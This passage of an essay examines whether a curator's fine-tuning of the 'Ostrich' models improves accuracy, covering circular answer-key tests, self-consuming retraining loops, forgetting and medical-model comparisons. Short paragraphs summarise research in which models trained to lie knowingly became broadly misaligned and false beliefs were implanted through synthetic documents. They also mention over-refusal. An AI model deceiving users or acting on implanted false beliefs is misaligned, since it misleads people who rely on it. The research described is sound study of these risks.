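Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to work, reliabilism seems to allow her to learn that it works merely by reading it. In 2002, Stewart Cohen extended the objection to other theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable makes it too easy for them to know that it is reliable.

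In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum suggests that the problem with Roxanne's procedure is that it is a "no-lose investigation", one she knows beforehand might support her conclusion and can't possibly undermine it. Titelbaum also imagines a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester's stories turn out to be true, but the king has still learned nothing, because he would have heard such stories either way.

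The AHA test comes very close to being a no-lose investigation of its answer key, though not of the model, which can score badly. Any disagreement with the key counts against the model, so no set of answers can reveal that the key is wrong. New models join the key partly by agreeing with the ones already in it. After a few additions, the models in the key will agree closely, but this doesn't show that they are right, because they would agree just as closely if they shared the same mistakes.

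A curator could reply that everyone reasons in a circle eventually. The philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on perception somewhere, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that this kind of reasoning needs only fairly modest restrictions, not a blanket ban.

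That reply is reasonable for eyesight, but it does little to defend an answer key. Alston pointed out that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence. Nobody can check perception without relying on perception, but a curator can compare a claim about nutrition with a trial or a measurement. It is harder to decide which comparisons are independent enough to count. Titelbaum notes that philosophers have said very little about what makes Roxanne's dipstick an independent check, and a curator who distrusts the people running the trials will dispute that the trials are independent.

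### From agreement to accuracy

On yes-or-no questions, there is a simple formula connecting the agreement score with accuracy. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model agrees with the key, and *c* the share on which the key is right. When the model agrees with the key, it is right if the key is right. When it disagrees, it is right if the key is wrong, because there are only two possible answers. If agreement is equally common on questions the key gets right and questions it gets wrong, then

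accuracy = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose fine-tuning raises agreement from 60% to 80%. The effect on accuracy depends entirely on the key:

| Share of questions the key gets right | Accuracy at 60% agreement | Accuracy at 80% agreement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% | +16 |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 46% | 38% | −8 |

The curator sees the same 20-point rise in every row. In general, the change in accuracy is (2*c* − 1) times the change in agreement, where *c* is the share of the key's answers that are right. If the published AHA scores of 42 and 55 are averages of +1s and −1s, Ostrich's agreement rose by 6.5 points in May 2025. That would raise accuracy by 2.6 points if the key is right 70% of the time, and lower it by 2.6 points if the key is right 30% of the time.

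The formula also implies that a model that agrees with the key on everything is exactly as accurate as the key. A curator who pushes agreement toward 100% is therefore relying on the key being more accurate than the model they started with.

Even a fairly good key can make a model worse, because the model's agreement is unlikely to be spread evenly across the key's right and wrong answers. For example, the key might get 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. A strong base model might agree with the key on 55 of the 70 and only 5 of the 30. Its agreement score is 60, but its accuracy is 80%, since it is also right on the 25 questions where it rejects the key's errors. After fine-tuning, it agrees on 60 of the 70 and 20 of the 30. Agreement has risen to 80, but accuracy has dropped to 70%, because the model corrected five mistakes and picked up fifteen.

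The key's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the answers that changed. On each of those, either the base model or the key was wrong, and it is worth finding out which. Ostrich's agreement score rose when it switched to recommending ivermectin, even though that recommendation is an error.

This is why the choice of controversial questions matters so much. Nobody doubts that the key is right on an uncontroversial question, such as whether water contains hydrogen. Temiz is gradually removing such questions, which makes the ranking more sensitive but leaves the questions on which people disagree about *c*. If the base model and the key gave opposite answers to every remaining question, the key's accuracy would be 100% minus the base model's. A curator who believes that the base model is wrong on most of them will see a rise in agreement with the key as progress, and a critic who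 believes the opposite will see it as damage. A higher score isn't evidence for either view, since both people expected it.

### How a mild preference takes over

The formula compares two versions of a model, but over many rounds the curator's choices also change which answers there are to choose from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the long-run result when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs after people have picked their favourites. Something similar happens when users of image generators pick one of four pictures to enlarge and the chosen pictures later enter training data.

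In each round, the model produces *K* outputs and a person picks one of them. The chance of picking output *x* is proportional to e^r(*x*), where the reward r(*x*) represents how much the person likes it. The next model trains only on the picks. If *K* is large, the new probability of each output is close to

new p(*x*) = old p(*x*) × e^r(*x*) / (average of e^r over the old outputs)

Outputs with an above-average value of e^r become more common, and the rest become rarer. Whether an output is true affects how common it becomes only if the curator prefers true answers.

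Suppose a model gives a certain false answer 10% of the time and the true answer 90% of the time. The curator didn't write the false answer and isn't sure it is right, but would choose it two times out of three if the two were side by side. Under this rule, the odds of the false answer double every round. Its share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over five rounds, and exceeds 99% by the tenth. In the first five rounds, the agreement score on this question rises while accuracy falls from 90% to 22%.

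Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r keeps growing. In each round it rises by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward within the model's reach. The variance measures how much the outputs still differ in how well the person likes them, so the growth feeds on variety. In the example, the largest step is from 47% to 64%, when the model is almost evenly split. In the end only the best-liked outputs are left, the variance is zero and the score stops rising. A curator might take that plateau as a sign that the model has learned all it can from the sources. It may only mean that there are no disliked answers left to reject.

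The researchers tested this on a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When they rewarded images that a classifier took for aeroplanes, the generator collapsed to producing aeroplanes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was surer of some classes than others. Similarly, if a curator simply likes plain, confident answers, the model may drift toward whichever claims the sources state most boldly.

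Using real photographs for two-thirds of the training images kept the classes roughly even, and the reward rose for a while and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the share of original data is large enough, the model can't move more than a fixed distance from its starting point.

They assume that the person's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets those tastes move a little toward the model's outputs in every round. Without outside data, almost any output can become both the only thing the model produces and the thing the person likes best, if it has a big enough head start. With enough fixed reference data, the process settles on the same result wherever it starts.

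A curator's opinions could plausibly change after months of reading one model's answers. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their opinions on the subject. Ostrich's answer key can change even if Temiz's opinions don't, because it includes models from the same family.

### Past the truth and on to the curator

The loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied includes no correct answer to measure the model against, so their results don't show when retraining makes a model more accurate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds one by studying linear regression, a simple statistical model that has true parameters, θ*, to learn. In each round, the current model generates data and a verifier, which could be a person or another model, accepts or rejects each data point according to how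 well it fits the verifier's own beliefs. The next model trains on the accepted data.

The middle of those beliefs is what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", θc, and its distance from θ* is the verifier's bias. They prove that after *k* rounds

average of ‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (average of ‖θ₀ − θc‖²) + noise

where ρ is smaller than 1, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's centre, wherever that is. A stricter verifier gets it there faster without changing the destination.

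For example, the truth could be at 0 on a number line, the curator at 1 and the model at −3, with each round halving the distance between the model and the curator.

| Round | Model's position | Distance from the curator | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The curator's measure improves every round, but the model's error disappears after two rounds and then grows back toward 1. The best time to stop was round 2, but the curator's measure doesn't distinguish that round from any other.

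This curator has still done some good, since an error of 1 is better than an error of 3. But if a model starts at −0.5, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, then rises to about 0.63 and 0.81 on its way to 1, twice what it was at the start. So the same curator who improves a poor model can make a good one less accurate. A recent Qwen or Gemma model is already good before fine-tuning, at least on subjects that its training data covered well.

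Yi and colleagues describe three possible outcomes, depending on how biased the verifier is. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, it gets worse overall and may collapse. The early improvement with a slightly biased verifier is real, because a model trained on little data makes random errors, and a verifier that discards the most extreme samples removes some of them. A curator may therefore be right that the first few rounds helped, but that doesn't mean the next ten will.

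Their simulations matched the theory. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre rather than the true parameters.

They also tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a separate verifier model, trained on 60,000 real images, rated most realistic. They measured how far the generated images differed from real ones using FID, where lower is better. The retrained generator reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on less data, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator had started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its score, which fits the point about strong base models.

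A second measure, the negative ELBO, measures how well a generator accounts for real images it hasn't seen, and lower is again better. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved until somewhere between the tenth and fifteenth round, then got worse and ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. FID was still improving in those later rounds, so anyone watching FID alone would have kept training. The verifier judged how realistic the images looked, which is closer to what FID measures than to what ELBO measures.

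For text, Yi and colleagues had a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones and retrained the model on those. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while the scores of a version retrained without filtering stayed about where they began. This supports the half of the theory that predicts improvement when summaries are selected using a good key. They didn't try a biased key on text.

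They also acknowledge that the mathematics assumes one true set of parameters, which may not exist for natural language. That assumption suits a question like the effect of a drug better than it suits a whole language model.

### When people wrote the training text

In both theories the model trains on its own outputs, but Ostrich has trained mostly on books, articles and posts that people wrote. This difference partly favours the curator.

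Under Ferbach and colleagues' rule, selection can only make existing outputs more or less common, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Training on a book, however, can teach a model answers it would never have produced, so a curator can add knowledge by choosing good sources that the base model wasn't trained on.

Training on fixed sources also shifts a model's answers less than repeated selection does. If 70% of the passages on some question support one answer, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of about 70%. More training on the same passages shouldn't raise that probability much further, unless the model overfits. Selecting the winning answers round after round would push it toward 100%.

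The theories fit best where a curator does use the test to select. Temiz's lottery gave higher-scoring copies of Gemma 3 a better chance of further training. This is close to Ferbach and colleagues' rule, but with whole models in place of single answers, and the differences in score between the copies provide the variety that the rule depends on. A curator who looks up the "mistakes" on a test and adds sources to correct them is also selecting, using the answer key to define what counts as a mistake. Temiz also plans to train on an Ostrich model's own writing, which would bring the project even closer to the loop in the theories.

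The real photographs kept the model stable because they represented the full range of classes, whatever the reward favoured. A curator's library may not have the same effect, even though it is human-written, because the curator chose it with the same preferences that shaped the answer key. Training on it in every round holds the model close to the library. To steady the model as the photographs did, the curator would have to mix in ordinary text that they hadn't selected for its views.

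### The case for repeating curation

In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young makes an optimistic case for repeating this sort of process. Young proposes training a model on documents, having it remove those that break written rules, training a new model on what remains, and repeating. Because the model filters existing documents, this is closer to what curators do than the loops described above. However, Young has in mind harmful material such as explicit toxicity, and training from scratch rather than fine-tuning.

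The process must end because each round can only remove documents, and there are finitely many. It ends when a model trained on the remaining documents flags none of them for removal. If each round removes a share *p* of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the original harmful documents is left after *n* rounds. Even with diminishing returns, a first round that catches 80% and a second that catches half of the rest together remove 90%.

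Young's best argument is that training documents are easier to oversee than parameters. Anyone can read a random sample of the documents, but it is very hard to tell what a model has learned by inspecting its parameters. The removed documents are just as revealing, because they show what kinds of material the filter rejects. A curator who published both the kept and the removed documents would give outsiders far more information than a score does.

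But the arithmetic works equally well for any target. If each round of filtering removes half of the remaining documents that contradict the curator, about 3% of them will be left after five rounds, whether they were true or false. Overtly toxic text is also easier to recognise than a false claim about a vitamin, which may look exactly like a true one. Young acknowledges that the process guarantees only self-consistency, that its result is no better than the rules it starts from, and that nobody has yet tested it. A model's favourable rating of its own training data has much the same problem as Roxanne's gauge.

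### When several curators' models train on each other

So far the curator could count on a rising score, but the score can fail to rise when models built by people with different preferences train on each other's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), Zhang, Wei and Zhang studied two image generators, one curated towards warm colours and the other towards cool ones. Each trained on real images and curated images, some of which came from the other generator.

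They then added 2,000 curated images to the 8,000 images that the warm generator trained on in each round, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of its generated training images came from the cool generator, this made its outputs warmer, as intended. In a setting where that share was larger, the extra curation made its outputs less warm, because some of the added images had come from the cool generator.

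Zhang and colleagues also give a worked example in which curation aimed roughly at the right goal moves the final result away from it. This is less convincing than the experiment because, with the numbers they chose, retraining would swing further from that result in each round and never reach it. For text, the danger is still mostly theoretical, since their test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, didn't produce a reversal either. Two copies trained entirely on each other's data for different tasks, and their scores on their own tasks barely changed.

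Adding a second person with different views doesn't automatically remove the circularity. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse repeated retraining in which a model's owner and its users both select outputs. They prove that no process of the kind they study can preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the model's starting point all at once.

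In all of this work, "alignment" means matching somebody's preferences, and the warm generator's score fell for reasons unrelated to truth. A curator who trains on other people's fine-tunes could also see the score fall, either because the other curator was wrong or because the other curator was right and the test's answer key was wrong.

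## What does training on new material do to the facts a model already knew?

Fine-tuning a model only on true sources can still make it less accurate. The training that adds new facts changes parameters that also store old ones, so the model may start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The curator's test will probably miss these errors, because its questions cover the subjects of the chosen sources and the lost facts can be about something else. The AHA test is especially likely to miss them as its uncontroversial questions disappear.

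### Sorting facts into known and unknown

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Several researchers had suspected that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

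They first had to find out which facts the model knew. They asked it each question ten times, each time after a different random set of four worked examples. Every time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
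|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right all ten times | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right some of the time | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact was highly known. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. These groups apply only to this model, so the facts would have to be sorted again for a different base model.

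### What the unknown facts did

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts that were new to the model. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 passes and tested it on questions about other facts, so it had to answer from what it had learned before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell as the share of new facts rose, and long training made this effect much larger.

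The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts, which answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on highly known facts went from 98.7% to 98.4%.

The damage comes late because the model learns unknown facts slowly. At the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes, it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set but few of the unknown ones. This is probably because the known examples all train the model to do the same thing, which is to answer briefly from memory. It has to memorise each unknown fact separately, since learning where one village is doesn't help it locate another.

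A simple formula fits the results well. If *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has already learned, then

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

In a training set where half the examples are unknown, learning all of those raises *u* from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the measured fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set didn't include, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

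Stopping training early prevents most of the damage to what the model already knew, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. A curator wants the model to learn those facts, and its score on a test made from the same sources would keep rising as it learned them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model got about 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, and declined 41%, whereas training on the original answers gave 43% right and 57% wrong. After this change to "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell with longer training.

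### Why similar facts interfere

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and scored it on facts of every kind. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts they had kept out of training.

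Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data left out the new facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points. The small model's accuracy fell more on facts it only maybe knew, from about 64% to 43%.

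| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None to learn | 95.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The adapter, often an individual's only option, reduced the loss of old facts by about a third. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, protected those facts by preventing the model from learning new ones.

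Self-distillation did much better. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued training on everything with an extra penalty:

loss = usual loss + λ × (distance between the model's word probabilities and the frozen copy's)

The penalty lets the model learn a new answer but discourages other changes to its outputs. It would probably also slow down a curator who wants to reverse a claim the base model makes, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this case.

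To find out why new facts displace old ones, researchers invented places and taught a model which countries they were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on as many facts about the random labels lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

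Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table in which similar names share storage. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Milan is in Greece" rises by roughly

learning rate × (push toward the answer "Greece") × (similarity between "Bergadena" and "Milan")

If enough of these shifts add up, the model answers Greece instead of Italy when asked which country Milan is in. The same training with a random label does little harm because the label has little in common with Milan.

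This is good evidence that hallucination isn't only a habit of answering without knowledge, because both kinds of invented place would teach that habit equally well. But the habit and the similarity between names may both contribute, since similarity doesn't easily explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw losses on unrelated kinds of question.

If the explanation also holds for ordinary text, training on a book about obscure herbs would mainly risk making the model less accurate about common ones. A curator who tests the model only on the obscure herbs, or only on disputed claims about the common ones, wouldn't notice the drop in accuracy.

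Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. A judge model preferred Qwen's answers to the reference answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before fine-tuning. During the same training, Qwen's accuracy on known facts fell from about 82% to 79.5%, a loss that anyone relying only on the judge would have missed.

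### Matching the training text to the model

Another way to protect known facts is to remove unfamiliar claims from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. The main base model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

FLAME, an older method, replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answer but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT-cut starts from the human answer and deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. In Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues' main proposal, the base model answers five questions about each claim, twice each. The method keeps the claim if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict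 it.

The fine-tuned models then described 500 varied entities and wrote 500 short biographies, and other models checked each claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Supported claims, entities | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
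| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite raised the biographies' score on a common summary measure from 34.1 to 76.4, but refusals get full marks on that measure. The claim counts are more informative. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported ones fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. That is an improvement for a reader who would rather have no biography than a mostly invented one.

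In a separate test, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in otherwise similar training answers. When all the claims in the training answers were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. That fell to 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may therefore achieve little, although the answers with fewer known claims were also shorter.

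These methods suit a curator who wants to change a model's tone or format. They can't teach the model new facts, because they delete from the training material whatever it doesn't already know. Recall Rewrite also keeps any false belief that the base model states consistently.

A curator who tries to overturn such beliefs also risks making the model misaligned in other ways. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a true correction and a false claim look alike to a model when both contradict what it has learned. In its experiments, models trained to answer falsely when they knew the right answer, and never to admit it, became misaligned more broadly. Few books teach that kind of deception, so the risk from an honest correction may be much smaller.

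### False claims that come with a warning

Some curators include debunkings, which repeat a claim to reject it. Their format probably matters, because training on an article that says "many people think vitamin C cures colds, but it doesn't" also makes the words of the myth more probable. In a question-and-answer pair, the myth can go in the question, and training usually reinforces only the correction.

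Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to give less weight to statements with a particular label. They gave historical figures made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking the aliases to the figures. One random string marked statements that agreed with the other training data, and a second marked statements that contradicted it. In later training, the model absorbed new statements marked with the first string more than those marked with the second. Models in *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly learned to repeat the claims of whichever of two invented news sources had been right more often.

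Even when false statements were labelled as unreliable, training on them made the model slightly less accurate than training on no statements at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model linked the alias and the name simply because they appeared together. Their labels were meaningless strings, and a warning in plain English might work better or worse.

Warning a model after training that it has learned something false does little to change its answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 machine-written documents per claim that treated the claim as true. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. For most of the claims,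 it still gave the false answer almost as often as before. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, were easier to dislodge.

Further training that leaves out a false claim doesn't reliably remove it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models that had learned false capital cities went through 2,048 more training steps without any mention of those countries. The number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the matching true statements did suppress the false answers. A curator who discovers a bad source should therefore add explicit corrections or return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it.

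In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) make the best case for including debunkings. They paired 1,611 false claims with fact-checkers' corrections and mixed them into ordinary question-and-answer data at a rate of 5%. Four open-weight models' average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims they hadn't seen, up from 45.8%.

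These are large gains, but a model that rejected everything would also reject all 200. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the danger of excessive refusal and leave it for later work. A curator who copies their method should also test whether the model still accepts true claims that sound like myths.

### Retesting what the base model knew

Fine-tuning in practice doesn't always cause as much forgetting as these experiments might suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they came from and found mostly low to moderate losses. Large models usually lost less, and merging models didn't reliably prevent losses. Further training on a specialised subject did little to improve performance on other subjects, which counts against Temiz's hope that good material has wide benefits.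 A curator can't predict the loss in a particular model from these averages and has to measure it.

An overall accuracy score can hide the facts a model loses in fine-tuning. Suppose a base model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it correctly answers 80 questions it previously missed but gets 60 of the original 600 wrong. Its score rises from 60% to 62%, even though it has lost a tenth of what it knew. Harmon and colleagues therefore count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

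Guessing can produce some of these changes. By their formula, if a test offers *n* options per question, the expected share that goes from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (*n* − 1)

On a yes-or-no test with 80% accuracy both times, that is 4% of all questions. Short open-answer questions are better for this purpose because lucky guesses are rare.

A small team can build its own retest from any public set of such questions. Before the first round of training, it asks the base model each question ten times, with different worked examples, and keeps about 1,000 that the model gets right every time. Some should be close to the subjects of the training sources and others far away, and the team keeps all of them out of the training data. A second list of facts that the model gets right only sometimes can give an early warning, since those facts were more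 fragile in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

The team should then test the base model on the list again with fresh examples. It will get a few answers wrong even though nothing has changed, because some facts made the list by luck. The team should compare later checkpoints with that error rate. If a checkpoint loses 5% of 1,000 facts, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. With only 100 facts, it would be more than 4 points.

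After every round, the team asks the same questions with the same settings and records how many answers have become wrong and how many have become refusals. It should always compare these results with the original base model's. A 1% loss per round looks harmless when compared with the previous checkpoint, but it compounds to about 18% after 20 rounds.

Reading the wrong answers also helps. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers added facts to a model in 20 successive rounds by repeating single statements. They looked at early facts that the model could no longer answer any question about. Of 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a later round. If a checkpoint's mistakes about common herbs include remedies from last month's book, the curator knows which source to look at.

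This retest can reveal damage but can't show that the new answers are true, so a curator also needs other checks. But a curator can use it without much trust in anyone else's opinions. A curator who disputes some of the facts can remove them from the list, as long as they do so before the first round, when nobody knows which ones the new checkpoint will get wrong.

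## Do reported gains survive a fair comparison with the base model?

The simplest way to check a fine-tuned model is to test it and its base model on the same questions. A small team can do this cheaply because the base model is free to download, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. The most evidence comes from medicine, where many teams have trained open-weight models on medical text and reported gains, and other researchers have retested the models on exam questions and hospital records. Most of the older gains shrank or disappeared. Several newer ones remained on retesting, especially where the training closely resembled the test.

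### Ten medical models and their bases

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their base models on 22 sets of text questions. Most of the medical models had been trained largely on biomedical research articles as raw text, the format Temiz also mostly used for Ostrich.

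Some questions tested medical knowledge and came from sources such as licensing exams and research abstracts. Eight datasets instead contained questions about clinical notes, such as whether a patient had asthma or what an abbreviation stood for. Jeong and colleagues left out models that had already been trained on the questions.

A model's accuracy can depend on how a prompt lays out the question and which worked examples come before it. The researchers therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and examples for each model on separate practice questions, and used the best one for the test. To account for chance, they resampled the test questions at random 10,000 times, each time subtracting the base model's accuracy from the medical model's. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and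 a tie otherwise.

| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

With three examples in the prompt, the medical models lost about three times as often as they won on medical knowledge, and about twice as often on clinical notes. The figure for clinical notes comes from only 30 comparisons, because most notes were too long to leave room for examples.

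A few models did improve on their base models. With three examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B won 46% of its comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, although its base was an early Mistral model and both had fairly low accuracy. On clinical notes, Med42-v1-70B won 75% of its comparisons without examples and 67% with them, and lost none. Its training data included medical questions with answers, often formatted as conversations.

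Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, in 88% of clinical-note comparisons when the prompt included no examples, but in none when it did. Llama 2 70B had no training in following instructions, so it may need examples before it can give a usable answer. The medical model's wins without examples may therefore reflect its ability to answer in the right form more than its medical knowledge.

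The losses can be misleading in the same way. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost every clinical-note comparison when the prompt contained no examples, often because it refused to answer or gave an irrelevant response. When the researchers forced it to choose an option letter, it won half of those comparisons. On knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt, forcing a choice also cut the medical models' losses from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their wins stayed at about 11%. This suggests that most of the medical models had about as much medical knowledge as their base models but had become worse at answering in the required form.

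Jeong and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on practice questions from the test datasets. After that, the models with earlier medical training won 53.8% of the comparisons on exam questions and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. They had almost no advantage on clinical notes, where 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

One likely reason is that the base models had already learned from much of the same research. Training on a curator's books may help more if they were missing from the base model's training data. These results show that training on relevant text can't be assumed to help, though they don't rule out that Ostrich learned something new.

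### How a prompt can produce a gain

Jeong and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the same models and test questions but took two shortcuts. They used the prompt that worked best for the medical model on its base model too, and they counted any higher score as a win, however small. Without worked examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

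Using the same prompt for a fine-tuned model and its base model favours whichever model the prompt suits, and the prompt alone can reverse a result. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its knowledge comparisons with its base model and lost 36.4% when each model had its own prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one of the exams, the two models' best layouts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

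Of the seven publications that introduced the medical language models, three didn't compare the new model with its base, and none tested whether the gain could be due to chance. More recently, *Fine-Tuned Small Language Model for Synthetic Clinical Data Generation* (2026) used the same prompt format for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and a version fine-tuned on medical data, and scored both by how closely their answers resembled the reference answers in a medical dataset. The fine-tuned version had been trained on that dataset, so part of its gain could have come from learning how the answers were written.

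The AHA test has a similar weakness. Temiz's instruction to be "a brave bot" may suit a model trained on contrarian sources better than it suits Gemma 3. A better prompt for Gemma 3 might have narrowed the gap between its score and Ostrich's. Describing the curator's views in the prompt might even have produced many of the preferred answers without fine-tuning.

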